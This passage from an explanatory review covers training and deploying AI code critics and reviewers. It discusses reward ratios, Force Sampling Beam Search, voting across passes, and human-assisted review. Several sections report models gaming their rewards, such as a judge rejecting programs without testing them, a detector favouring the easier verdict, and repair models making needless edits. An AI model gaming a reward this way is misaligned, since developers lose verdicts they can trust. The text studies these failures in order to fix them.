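A valid counterexample is `a = 1`, `n = 5`, `d = 2`, for which the reference returns 9 and the mutant returns 7. The checker runs the critic's input on both versions. It accepts the input if the reference works and the other version returns something different, crashes or runs out of time. The hidden tests would have exposed every mutant, but the researchers deliberately left them out of the reward, so each mutant stood in for a bug that an ordinary test suite misses.

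The two models were Qwen2.5-Coder, with three billion parameters, and the slightly larger Phi-3.5-mini. Both first learned the answer format from about a thousand examples, then trained on equal numbers of buggy and correct programs. The table shows the percentage of right verdicts on 337 buggy and 337 correct programs from exercises outside the training set.

| *pr/b* | Qwen, buggy programs | Qwen, correct programs | Phi, buggy programs | Phi, correct programs |
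|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66 | 80 | 65 | 74 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 | 97 | 49 | 94 |
| 2 | 74 | 79 | 66 | 78 |
| 3 | 93 | 45 | 87 | 52 |

At 0.95, both models almost stopped reporting bugs. At 1.25, Qwen's figure for buggy programs fell to 0% and Phi's to 7%. Both then began to recover, but neither had returned to its starting level when training ended. At 3, both models caught most of the bugs but recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs.

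Even with a ratio of 2, the share of correct verdicts across both kinds of program combined rose only modestly, from 73% to about 77% for Qwen and from about 70% to 72% for Phi. Their counterexamples did become more reliable. Qwen's were valid 80% of the time, up from 73%.

Each ratio had only one run per model, and the gap between 0.95 and 2 is too wide to locate the threshold on code precisely. The same researchers' experiments on a logic task and on school mathematics tested more ratios and give better evidence for a threshold near 1. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed on any of the tasks.

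The comparison between *pr* and *b* should apply to a critic of any size with this kind of reward, but the values 1.36, 2.1 and 2.2 come from two small models reading functions a few lines long, each with at most one small change. A critic that writes several comments on a long program gives no single verdict to reward with *b*, and its chance of proving a bug would vary greatly from one bug to the next. A developer would have to measure *p* again for each new model and kind of code.

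### Paying generously first

A lower reward for counterexamples gives a critic less reason to call correct programs buggy, but it may fall below the break-even point. Bottman and Oblomkov proposed starting with a high reward, so that the model keeps looking for counterexamples and gets better at finding them. The developer lowers the reward once the model's success rate is high enough to keep *pr/b* above 1 after the cut.

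The schedule was tested only on the logic task, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. In this task, the answer "does not follow" corresponds to "buggy", because the model can support it with a complete list of the statements that do follow.

On the easier version, 100 steps of training at a ratio of 3 raised one model's success rate from 77% to 87%. After the ratio was cut to 0.95 (calculated with the original success rate), the model still gave the right verdict on at least 89% of the statements that did not follow. Models trained at 0.95 from the start fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. On the harder version, three models trained with the schedule stayed above 67%, while three trained with the low reward throughout ended between 20% and 47%.

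A control experiment showed why the checker matters. It rewarded the verdict "does not follow" at random. The average reward at the start was the same as with the real checker, but better evidence did not increase it. All nine control runs that began below the break-even point collapsed. Of the nine matching runs with the real checker, five ended with the right verdict on at least 60% of the statements that did not follow.

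The schedule may be harder to use for code. A ratio of 3 was safe on the logic task, but on code it led both models to reject about half of the correct programs. On the harder logic task, the generous phase rewarded only answers with a valid proof, whichever verdict the model gave. For code, tests can't provide such a proof that a program is correct.

The logic task also gave evidence that a collapsed model can still tell the two cases apart. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activity before reinforcement learning. When they applied it to the collapsed models, it still gave nearly all the statements that followed logically higher scores than those that did not. They did not repeat this test on code, so it is unclear whether a critic that stops reporting bugs has also stopped detecting them.

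### Easy verdicts in larger models

*VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes a similar problem with real vulnerabilities, in a seven-billion-parameter model that decides whether code is vulnerable. During reinforcement learning, "vulnerable" earned the full reward only if the model also named the right type of weakness, while "benign" needed no further detail. The model began to miss far more vulnerabilities. The researchers suspected that it had learned to give the easier answer, but they did not test a corrected reward. They had also trained it only on examples that its teacher models got wrong, which could have contributed. *VULPO* (2025) reports that larger rewards for correctly identifying vulnerable code reduced a similar tendency in another detector.

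In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, the 35-billion-parameter Arbiter, to judge solutions to competitive programming problems. About 85% of its training programs were faulty, so when the reward depended only on the verdict, the model could do well by rejecting most programs without testing them. Its use of testing tools fell from 4.9 times per program to less than one. The training reward rose, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

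Their solution was to pay very little for an unsupported rejection. If a program was faulty, the model could earn:

- 0.05 for rejecting it;
- 0.15 for a script that ran and produced a legal input;
- 0.75 if that input broke the program;
- 0.05 for naming the type of failure.

Arbiter received the full reward of 1.00 for accepting a program that passed the official tests, since no input could prove the program correct. Its accuracy on a benchmark of 900 programs, one-third of them correct, rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. Across that benchmark and another, the share of faulty programs for which it found a counterexample rose from 40.6% to 62.7%.

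The reward did not depend on the written diagnosis, but whether the counterexample worked was a reasonable guide to the diagnosis's quality. Three competitive programmers checked 400 diagnoses. Arbiter's counterexample worked for 71.6% of the diagnoses they judged correct and 10.3% of those they judged wrong or empty.

Deng and colleagues also tried a penalty for accepting faulty programs. On the harder problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that the model accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

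### How tests alone can produce hallucinated bugs

A model can also learn to see bugs in correct code when its reward doesn't depend on judging whether the code has a bug. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair Python programs that each contained a one-line bug, and rewarded them only for passing the tests. These were repair models rather than critics, but changing correct code amounts to acting on a hallucinated bug.

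Late in training, a four-billion-parameter model's average edit grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines. On 200 correct programs not used in training, the share it left unchanged fell from 30.8% to 20.5%. The reward did not penalize unnecessary edits as long as the program passed, and because every training program had a bug, the model was never rewarded for returning one unchanged.

Penalising long edits is the obvious remedy, but the length of an edit says little about whether it works. Zhan and colleagues instead rewarded edits that repair something:

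```
reward = 2/3 × (1 if the program passes its tests, otherwise 0) + 1/3 × F1
```

F1 here combines the share of the model's edited lines that were necessary with the share of bugs it fixed. To check a fix, the training program starts from a known correct repair, substitutes the model's edit for the corresponding part, and runs the tests. Suppose a model fixes the only bug, which is on one line, but also rewrites two other lines. Only a third of its edited lines were necessary, so F1 is 0.5 and the reward is about 0.83, instead of the 1 it would have received for changing only the faulty line.

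The table compares this reward with tests alone. All figures are percentages except the number of edited lines.

| Model size and training | Buggy programs repaired | Lines edited | Correct programs left unchanged | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, before | 36.5 | 15.3 | 30.6 | 19.3 |
| 4 billion, tests alone | 55.1 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 17.8 |
| 4 billion, PreciseCoder | 55.3 | 3.0 | 48.0 | 13.5 |
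| 9 billion, before | 41.2 | 13.7 | 36.6 | 18.7 |
| 9 billion, tests alone | 63.9 | 11.9 | 30.7 | 11.4 |
| 9 billion, PreciseCoder | 62.5 | 3.0 | 51.6 | 11.8 |
| 27 billion, before | 72.9 | 7.4 | 31.1 | 15.5 |
| 27 billion, tests alone | 76.3 | 7.9 | 26.9 | 12.6 |
| 27 billion, PreciseCoder | 79.3 | 2.6 | 45.8 | 11.1 |

The evidence that training with tests alone leads models to make longer edits is mixed. On these test programs, only the largest model edited more lines after training than before. But at every size, a smaller share of the edited lines was necessary after training, and the model changed more programs that were already correct. Yet it broke fewer of them, so many of its needless changes must have been harmless, though a person would still have had to review them.

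The instructions exaggerated the problem by telling the model that the code had bugs even when it had none. When Zhan and colleagues asked the models to check for a bug first, the untrained nine-billion-parameter model left 71.0% of correct programs unchanged, compared with 51.5% after training on tests alone and 73.7% for PreciseCoder. With fairer instructions, most of PreciseCoder's advantage over the untrained model disappeared, but the damage from training on tests alone remained. Stronger models are also susceptible to misleading instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol changed 52% of the correct programs when told that they had bugs.

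### Correct programs and both error rates

The most direct protection against hallucinated bugs is to include correct programs in the training. Zhan and colleagues added 1,055 of them to 5,274 buggy ones and rewarded the model for leaving them unchanged. Even under the misleading instructions, the four- and nine-billion-parameter models left 73.7% and 71.8% of unseen correct programs unchanged, well above PreciseCoder's figures. But this lowered their repair rates somewhat compared with tests alone, to 50.6% and 61.3%.

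Bottman and Oblomkov tried the reverse, removing the correct programs from Qwen's training at a ratio of 1.25. After 30 steps, the model called every program buggy, including the correct ones.

That model would have scored perfectly on a test set of only faulty programs. Deng and colleagues built their benchmark partly because an existing one had this flaw. Developers therefore need to know both the share of buggy programs that the critic misses and the share of correct programs that it flags.

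A single check during training can mislead. At a ratio of 1.25, Qwen reported no bugs at step 40 but 39% of the bugs by step 100. At a ratio of 3, it recognised 13% of correct programs at step 30 and 45% at the end. The training reward can't replace repeated checks, since Arbiter's reward rose while its accuracy stagnated.

Small differences in the reward formula can determine whether a critic learns to invent errors or overlook them. The overeager mathematics critic that Xi and colleagues trained earned 1 for getting a wrong answer corrected but only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. Equal rewards for both made a critic overcautious.

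The balance matters more when bugs are rare. Half of the programs in Bottman and Oblomkov's test set were buggy. Suppose that only 100 programs in 1,000 have a bug. At the table's rates, Qwen trained at a ratio of 3 would flag 93 of the buggy programs and 495 of the correct ones, so only about 16% of the programs it flagged would have a bug. Trained at a ratio of 2, it would flag 74 buggy programs and 189 correct ones, which raises that share to about 28%.

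## Deciding how many problems to report

Training affects how readily a critic labels something a bug, but developers can still control how many possible bugs the reader sees. They can make the critic write longer critiques, run it several times on the same program, or discard some of its comments.

Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more hallucinated ones. McAleese and colleagues found the same pattern across models, with those that hallucinated more bugs also catching more real ones. An invented example shows why. Suppose a critic has six suspicions about a program, with a 90%, 60%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% chance of being right. If it reports only the first two, the reader gets 1.5 real bugs and 0.5 hallucinated ones on average. If it reports all six, the reader gets 2.25 real bugs and 3.75 hallucinated ones. The last four comments increase the number of real bugs found by half,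 but most of those comments are false.

Nitpicks increase for a simpler reason. Once a critique has covered the serious problems, only minor ones are left to mention.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

To counter the caution that CriticGPT had learned in training, McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, that makes the trained critic keep looking and then uses the reward model to choose among the results. (A beam search extends several texts at once and keeps only the best few after each round.)

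The search relies on the format of the critiques, in which each comment follows a quoted passage:

1. Start the critique with the characters that open a quotation, which forces the critic to pick out some part of the program. Sample four continuations.
2. Score the critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the end marker from each of the two, along with any last paragraph that quotes nothing, and open another quotation. Sample four continuations of each.
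4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been four rounds of sampling.
5. Choose the best critique from all the rounds, using the formula below.

```
final score = reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages
```

The first round produces four critiques. Each of the three later rounds extends two critiques in four ways each, which adds eight, for a total of 4 + 3 × 8 = 28. A continuation can include more than one quoted passage, so a critique can have more than four quoted passages after four rounds.

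The third step removes paragraphs that only ask for "these issues" to be addressed, like the one that ended the "/safedir" critique. The critic must then comment on something else, whether or not the program has another bug. The reward model is meant to reject the result if it is poor.

The length modifier sets how much an extra quoted passage is worth. In this invented example, the reward model prefers short critiques, and the winner changes with the modifier:

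| Critique | Quoted passages | Reward score | Final score, modifier 0.1 | Final score, modifier 0.3 | Final score, modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.6 | **1.8** | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| B | 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | **2.4** | 3.2 |
| C | 6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 | **3.4** |

B's two extra passages lower its reward by 0.4 points compared with A, or 0.2 each, so B overtakes A once the modifier exceeds 0.2, and C overtakes B above 0.4. If CriticGPT's reward scores are on the same scale as InstructGPT's, a drop of 0.3 means raters would prefer the version without the extra passage about 57% of the time. A modifier of 0.3 would therefore allow additions that a small majority of raters would not want.

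The bonus is the same for a passage about a security hole as for one about a variable name, so severity matters only as far as the reward score reflects it. The bonus applies only to the final choice. In earlier rounds, the search keeps the two critiques with the highest reward scores, regardless of length.

### CriticGPT's trade-off curve

McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, at which CriticGPT quoted an average of two, three, four and five passages per critique. In most of their results, "CriticGPT" refers to the version with the third setting, which averaged four.

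Across the four settings, more comprehensive critiques of the natural bugs in ChatGPT's answers also contained more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. The developer can adjust this trade-off after training, without changing the critic.

The search could not make up for a weaker critic. With the same reward model and search procedure, ChatGPT's critiques averaged four to seven quoted passages, but no setting gave high precision.

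McAleese and colleagues did not know which point on the curve would most help the people rating ChatGPT's answers. To find out, they would have had to collect ratings and train a model separately for each setting, which they considered prohibitively expensive. They also acknowledged that CriticGPT's rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs was still quite high in absolute terms.

The reward model can also help decide which critiques to show at all. When the researchers applied CriticGPT to ChatGPT's general training data, they tried prioritizing the answers whose critiques had the highest reward scores. This raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of hallucinations. Ranking answers this way is useful when reviewers cannot read everything, though answers with low-scoring critiques may still contain bugs.

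### What a comment is worth

A curve shows which combinations are possible, but choosing one requires knowing what a missed bug and a false alarm cost. Trębacz and colleagues, who built a later code reviewer for OpenAI's programming agent Codex, expressed the value of a comment as:

```
value = P(correct) × saving − checking cost − P(incorrect) × false-alarm cost
```

The reader benefits from learning about a real bug but has to check every comment, right or wrong. A wrong comment can do further damage, such as leading the reader to make an unnecessary change that breaks working code.

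Write *p* for the probability that the comment is correct, *S* for the saving, *V* for the checking cost and *F* for the false-alarm cost. The comment is worth making when:

```
p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0
p × (S + F) > V + F
p > (V + F) / (S + F)
```

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If catching the bug would save 60 minutes, the critic should report it when its confidence is above 15/70, or about 21%. If catching it would save only 10 minutes, the threshold is 15/20, or 75%. A critic should therefore report a possible security hole even at low confidence, but a possible inefficiency only at fairly high confidence.

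The formula also shows why a correct comment can be a nuisance. If fixing a problem saves 5 minutes and checking the comment takes 5, the threshold is 100%. If the fix saves less than that, the comment is never worthwhile. Trębacz and colleagues gave the example of a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

The threshold for reporting a problem is lower when the problem is easier to check. For example, if the critic supplies a test that demonstrates the bug, and that cuts checking from 5 minutes to 1, the threshold for the 10-minute bug falls from 75% to 55%.

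Trębacz and colleagues did not publish values for these costs. They gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that is slow or noisy, and called the balance they chose an "opinionated guess". That loss of trust is hard to fit into a formula that values each comment separately, since the tenth false alarm in a week probably does more harm than the first. The formula also depends on the critic's probabilities being realistic. A critic that is right half the time when it claims to be 80% sure will report too much.

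The right threshold differs between projects, so the Codex reviewer lets users set it in their instructions. Trębacz and colleagues produced their own trade-off curve by varying the instructions, from asking for only the most critical and certain problems to asking for as many findings as possible.

They also set a different balance for critics that check a model's programs during training. Nobody has to read those critiques, so catching more mistakes is worth some extra false alarms. There is still a limit, because a model trained with an oversensitive checker may start to write overly cautious code. The best point on the curve, which McAleese and colleagues asked about, may therefore be different for human raters and for automated training.

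### Pooling and voting

A critic can also review the same program several times. Its output varies between passes, so it may find a bug in a later pass that it missed earlier. The developer can then report every problem found in any pass, or only those found in several.

Suppose that a real bug appears in half of the passes and a particular false claim in a tenth of them, and that the passes are independent. If a claim appears in each pass with probability *p*, then over *n* passes:

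```
P(at least one pass reports it)  = 1 − (1 − p)^n
P(at least two passes report it) = 1 − (1 − p)^n − n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)
```

The table shows the share of real bugs and false claims that would survive each rule with eight passes. The last column assumes a program with 2 real bugs and 20 things the critic might wrongly object to.

| Passes that must agree | Real bugs kept | False claims kept | Average report |
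|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooling) | 99.6% | 57% | 2.0 real, 11.4 false |
| 2 | 96.5% | 19% | 1.9 real, 3.7 false |
| 3 | 86% | 4% | 1.7 real, 0.8 false |
| 5 (a majority) | 36% | 0.04% | 0.7 real, 0.01 false |

Requiring a second vote removes two-thirds of the false claims that pooling would report and loses very few bugs. Requiring a majority removes almost every false claim but loses most of the bugs.

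Voting works only when real bugs turn up in more of the critic's passes than false claims do. A subtle bug that the critic finds in only a tenth of its passes would meet a two-vote rule 19% of the time, the same rate as a false claim that appears equally often. Voting therefore works worst on subtle bugs, which are the ones people most need help finding.

Bugbot, a code reviewer made by the company Cursor, used voting when it launched in July 2025. A post on Cursor's user forum, *Bug bot efficiency*, quotes the company's description. Bugbot reviewed each change in eight parallel passes, each with the parts of the change in a different random order. It grouped similar bugs and dropped any that only one pass had found. Cursor called this majority voting, but as described, a bug needed only two of the eight votes. Bugbot then removed unwanted categories, such as compiler warnings, and had another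 model check for false positives. The forum user who wrote the post objected that running a model so many times was too expensive and slow for their projects.

Cursor later replaced the fixed sequence with an agent that decides where to look more closely. According to another forum post, *Building a better Bugbot*, the team's earlier instructions had tried to restrain the model, but the team now encouraged it to investigate anything suspicious and relied on tools and later checks to remove mistakes.

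Over about 40 major experiments, the share of reported bugs that programmers fixed before merging rose from about 52% to over 70%. Zhao gives a more recent figure of 78% in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*. These are Cursor's own numbers, and they do not isolate the effect of dropping the vote.

A filter can raise such a percentage by throwing away real bugs along with false ones. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) argues that a precision figure means little without the number of real bugs the filter removed. In Bugbot's case, the number of fixed bugs per pull request more than doubled over the same experiments, so the improvement did not come just from reporting less.

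Zeng and colleagues tested a method between pooling and voting. They had a model review each pull request ten times, then gave it all ten reviews and asked it to combine them into one, keeping valid points and dropping mistakes. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4%. Judging from the published scores, precision barely changed, from 16.9% to about 17.1%. The model found more than twice as many known issues at about the same proportion of wrong comments, so the number of wrong comments must also have roughly doubled.

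Most of the benefit of merging reviews came from the first five. Merging five reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a slightly better balance of precision and recall than one review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, at about two-thirds of the cost.

### Why repeated passes share mistakes

The calculation for eight passes assumed that the mistakes in each pass were independent. But passes by the same model tend to repeat the same misunderstanding, because they share its training and instructions and lack the same information.

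Suppose, as an extreme case, that a tenth of the possible false claims appear in every pass and the rest never appear. A false claim still has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a given pass, but every voting rule keeps 10% of the possible false claims. Raising the requirement from two votes to five would remove no false claims and lose most of the real bugs.

Zeng and colleagues' analysis of 100 false alarms suggests that many have causes of this kind. In 48% of cases, the reviewer ignored the surrounding code, and in another 13% it lacked knowledge of the project's or field's conventions. For example, it flagged the expression `is S.true`, which is the standard way to make this comparison in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A model that lacks knowledge of a convention will probably flag it in pass after pass, although Zeng and colleagues did not measure how often each false alarm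 recurred.

Real bugs appeared much less consistently. When Zeng and colleagues ran one model five times, it found only 27 of the benchmark's known issues in all five runs. A strict vote could therefore remove many real bugs while keeping a misunderstanding that the model repeats.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found a more general bias, in which models often judge correct code as failing its requirements. More elaborate prompts can make this worse. Voting doesn't correct a tendency to find fault that the voters share, because it only cancels out errors that point in different directions.

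*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in which more than 80 AI agents endorsed a flaw that did not exist, including ten assigned specifically to review it. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker send altered messages and learn from OpenSSL's responses whether each one decrypted to correctly formatted data. The agents assumed that correct formatting meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key. But even when an altered message decrypts to correctly formatted data, OpenSSL recovers a wrong key and fails the next check, just as it does when the formatting is incorrect. Another agent compiled OpenSSL, ran three test cases, and found that the responses were identical.

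Agents can also unanimously dismiss a real bug. In the same project, they rejected a flaw in the image library lcms2 because they thought triggering it would take an impractical 174-megabyte file. An agent with different instructions found a way to trigger it with a 4.8-kilobyte file, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number. These are two cases from one person's project, so they do not show how often unanimous agents are wrong.

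*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation weakens a vote. If γ is the correlation between voters, the spread of their votes matches that of a smaller number of independent voters:

```
effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)
```

If the correlation between passes is 0.3, eight passes are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 3.3. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand passes are equivalent to only about ten. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) adds that repeated answers from one model can look convincing because the model repeats its errors consistently.

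Using different models should help if they make different mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work, ten of them code. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

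By contrast, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different companies are about as correlated as judges from the same company. Song also cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found on one set of tests that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

Correlation also affects how many votes a developer should require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that the best threshold can change when errors occur together, particularly when missing a problem and raising a false alarm aren't equally harmful. A threshold calculated for independent passes, like the two-vote rule in the example, is therefore only a starting point, and the developer needs to test it on programs with known bugs and on correct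 ones.

### What repeated readings cost

Dong (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote solutions to short Python exercises. The test set contained 110 faulty programs, which passed the tests the model could see but failed a hidden set, and 150 that passed both. The bugs occurred naturally and were harder than average to find because they had already survived some testing.

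The main reviewer was GPT-5.6-terra, a general-purpose OpenAI model rather than a trained critic. It read the task, the visible tests and the program, and marked each problem it found as either serious enough to block the program or advisory. Dong counted a program as flagged if any reading turned up a blocking problem.

| Readings | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
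| 1 | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
| 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| 20, by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| 8, with an extra instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% |

The 4.5% follows from other published figures. If each reading had the same independent 10.7% chance of flagging any given faulty program, eight readings would have flagged about 60% of the faulty programs, twice the actual share. Some bugs were evidently much easier to notice than others, and repeated readings often found the same easy ones again.

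The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points, so the reviewer had not reached a limit. But the trade-off stayed almost constant from two readings to eight, with about 1.6 to 1.7 more percentage points of faulty programs flagged for each additional point of correct ones. Further readings made the reviewer flag more programs without making it noticeably better at telling faulty programs from correct ones.

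Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how many programs are faulty. About 11% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were faulty. In 1,000 such programs, going from one reading to eight would flag about 21 more faulty programs and 103 more correct ones, so only 17% of the additional flags would be right. If checking a flag takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10, as assumed earlier, these flags would save time overall only if catching a bug saved more than about 80 minutes. For going from eight readings to twenty, catching a bug would have to save more than about 140 minutes.

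Even these figures somewhat overstate how many bugs the reviewer found, because a flag counted as a catch whether or not it identified the actual bug. Dong kept the comments from one reading, in which the reviewer commented on 9 of the 110 faulty programs. Two AI judges concluded that it had described the real failure in only 5 to 7 of those 9.

A flag on a program counted as correct was not always a mistake. In a repeat of the experiment, the reviewer flagged 20 of the 150 programs counted as correct. Two of those 20 gave a different answer from the reference solution on an input that the reviewer's comments suggested and the hidden tests did not cover.

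The twenty pooled readings also had limited variety, because eight came from a model running at temperature 0, which makes its output nearly the same each time. Pooling or voting can do little for a critic that keeps giving the same answer, and these eight readings together flagged only 1.8 percentage points more faulty programs than the first one alone.

Changing the instructions improved detection more than adding readings did. When Dong told GPT-5.6-terra to look for what the visible tests did not cover, eight readings flagged 60.9% of the faulty programs, compared with 48.2% for the twenty readings by three models. Both approaches flagged almost the same share of correct programs. The set of programs was small, so the exact difference is uncertain.

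Some of the remaining bugs may be impossible to identify reliably from the task description. Fifty-seven of the faulty programs went unflagged in all twenty readings. Two AI judges, one of which had also run the study, decided that in 44 of these cases the description did not make clear what behavior the hidden tests required. A reviewer could flag such a program only by guessing which interpretation the tests were based on.

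Unclear instructions also caused false alarms that could recur in every reading. In a separate experiment on scientific code, each program carried out one step of a larger problem, but the reviewer was given the whole problem as the task. Over eight readings, the reviewer flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because they did not solve all of it. After Dong rewrote the instructions to ask only for the relevant step, the reviewer flagged 36.0% of the correct programs, but it also flagged fewer of the faulty ones, 72.8% instead of 87.7%.

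## Whether people review better with a critic's help

A hallucinated bug does less harm if the reader of a critique recognises and deletes it. OpenAI built CriticGPT for people who would do this, so McAleese and colleagues also tested contractors working with the critic.

### Editing a critique that is already filled in

The contractors reviewed programs as before, but the critique form already contained a critique by CriticGPT. They could keep, delete or reword each comment, and add new ones. They often kept or deleted comments, but less often reworded them or added their own. Other contractors then rated the resulting critiques.

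Raters compared critiques that people wrote with and without CriticGPT's help, on ChatGPT answers with naturally occurring bugs. They preferred the assisted critiques in 60.4% of comparisons (95% interval roughly 56% to 65%). The assisted critiques were also substantially more comprehensive. They contained nitpicks and hallucinated bugs more often than the unassisted critiques, but less often than critiques CriticGPT wrote by itself.

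The teams did not beat CriticGPT alone, though. CriticGPT won 62.8% of its comparisons with unassisted contractors, a lead of 91 Elo points, compared with 73 for the teams. Under the Elo model, raters would prefer CriticGPT to a team about 52.5% of the time, which is a tie given the margins of error. The teams' critiques were also no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false and trivial comments.

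A contractor who submitted CriticGPT's critique without reading it would have done as well as CriticGPT. The 60.4% figure therefore shows that assisted contractors submitted better critiques, but not that they understood the programs better.

Choosing which comments to delete took judgment. The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those CriticGPT could have produced alone, at any setting of its length modifier, with the same rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. McAleese and colleagues did not compare the contractors with a second model that checks each comment, like the one in Cursor's Bugbot, so a cheaper filter might have done as well.

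Some false comments survived the editing. OpenAI acknowledged that its trainers sometimes make mistakes in their ratings after seeing a hallucinated bug. The paper gives no separate figure for how long assisted reviews took, so it is unclear whether the help saved time.

### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

The audit of ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless" is closer to the critic's intended use, because it measured people's ratings rather than the quality of written critiques. Reviewers with CriticGPT's help substantially lowered the rating of 24% of the answers it had objected to, while unassisted second raters did so for 6% of "flawless" answers in general.

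An invented example shows how much this difference between the two sets of answers could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers, of which unassisted second raters would mark down 60, and the critic objects to 250. There are two extreme possibilities:

- **The critic picks out bad answers perfectly.** All 60 are among the 250, so unassisted raters would have marked down 24% of the flagged answers anyway. The critiques would have added nothing to the raters' judgment.
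- **The critic objects at random.** Only about 15 of the 60 are among the 250, so unassisted raters would have marked down 6% of the flagged answers. The critiques would then account for the whole difference.

The truth is probably in between, but the paper does not give the share of answers that CriticGPT objected to, which would narrow the range. A matched test would give the same flagged answers to two groups of raters and show the critiques to only one group. Someone would also need to check the objections independently, because raters who believe a false complaint also lower their ratings.

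### Picking the program that works

In a third experiment, McAleese and colleagues directly measured whether critiques helped people judge code correctly. They used hard programming-contest problems with test suites that could establish which programs worked. Contractors saw two programs ChatGPT had written for the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to decide which was correct and could not run any code.

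The contractors did slightly better with the critiques, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People's accuracy fell steeply as the problems became harder, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic had too little computing power compared with the process that produced the programs. ChatGPT rarely solved these problems, so they had to sample many programs to get one that passed. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, for example, producing the correct program takes 100 attempts, while the critic gets one attempt to find what is wrong with the incorrect program in the pair. Repeated sampling also let the researchers find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, and the critic could not spot the bugs in these programs either. This critic was an early version without the search procedure, and the researchers did little to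 test whether more computing power would have helped.

Another likely reason is that the contractors had no good way to check the critic's claims. They could not run a suspicious input, as a rater can with "/safedir2", and had to trace the code by hand. They also had a critique of the correct program, and any bug reported there was presumably false. Both critiques listed plausible bugs, so they were little help to contractors who couldn't test them.

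*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites Sinha and colleagues (2025), who found that language models often struggle to show that a subtly wrong program is wrong, even when they can solve the problem themselves. A critic's programming skill therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it will help a reviewer.

### Professional developers who start from ChatGPT's review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied something closer to ordinary software work than the grading of ChatGPT's answers by OpenAI's contractors. The researchers recruited 29 developers, with an average of 11.4 years of programming experience, to review 12 small programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch or a to-do list. The researchers had put 48 issues into the programs. The developers could run the programs and their tests.

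Each developer reviewed up to three programs under different conditions. In one, they had no review to start from. In another, they started from a review that GPT-4 wrote in response to a one-sentence request. In the third, the researchers gave them a review that covered every injected issue and told them a machine had written it. This imitated a tool much better than any available at the time. The table compares the 24 reviews from each condition.

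| | No supplied review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| All issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the supplied review (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Different lines that the 24 reviews commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
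| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers given GPT-4's review wrote longer reviews but covered no more of the injected issues. GPT-4's review mentioned 42% of the issues on average, and the developers added very few of the rest. Unassisted reviewers found about half of all the issues. If the assisted developers had also found half of the 58% that GPT-4 missed, their total would have been about 71%. That estimate is probably too high, because issues that GPT-4 missed may be harder for people too, but the actual total was only 50%.

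The other results suggest that the developers searched less. They kept 89% of GPT-4's points, and subtracting these from the total leaves about 4.7 issues of their own per review, compared with 7.7 when they started without a review. They concentrated on the lines that GPT-4's review mentioned, and different reviewers of the same program listed more similar issues. GPT-4 missed a bug in a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers, and comments about other lines don't help a reviewer find it.

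Two outside developers rated each issue's severity from 1 to 3. The injected issues averaged 2.2, the additional ones that unassisted reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the additional ones that GPT-4 found averaged 1.6. Tufano and colleagues concluded that starting from GPT-4's review led people to report more minor issues without finding more of the severe ones.

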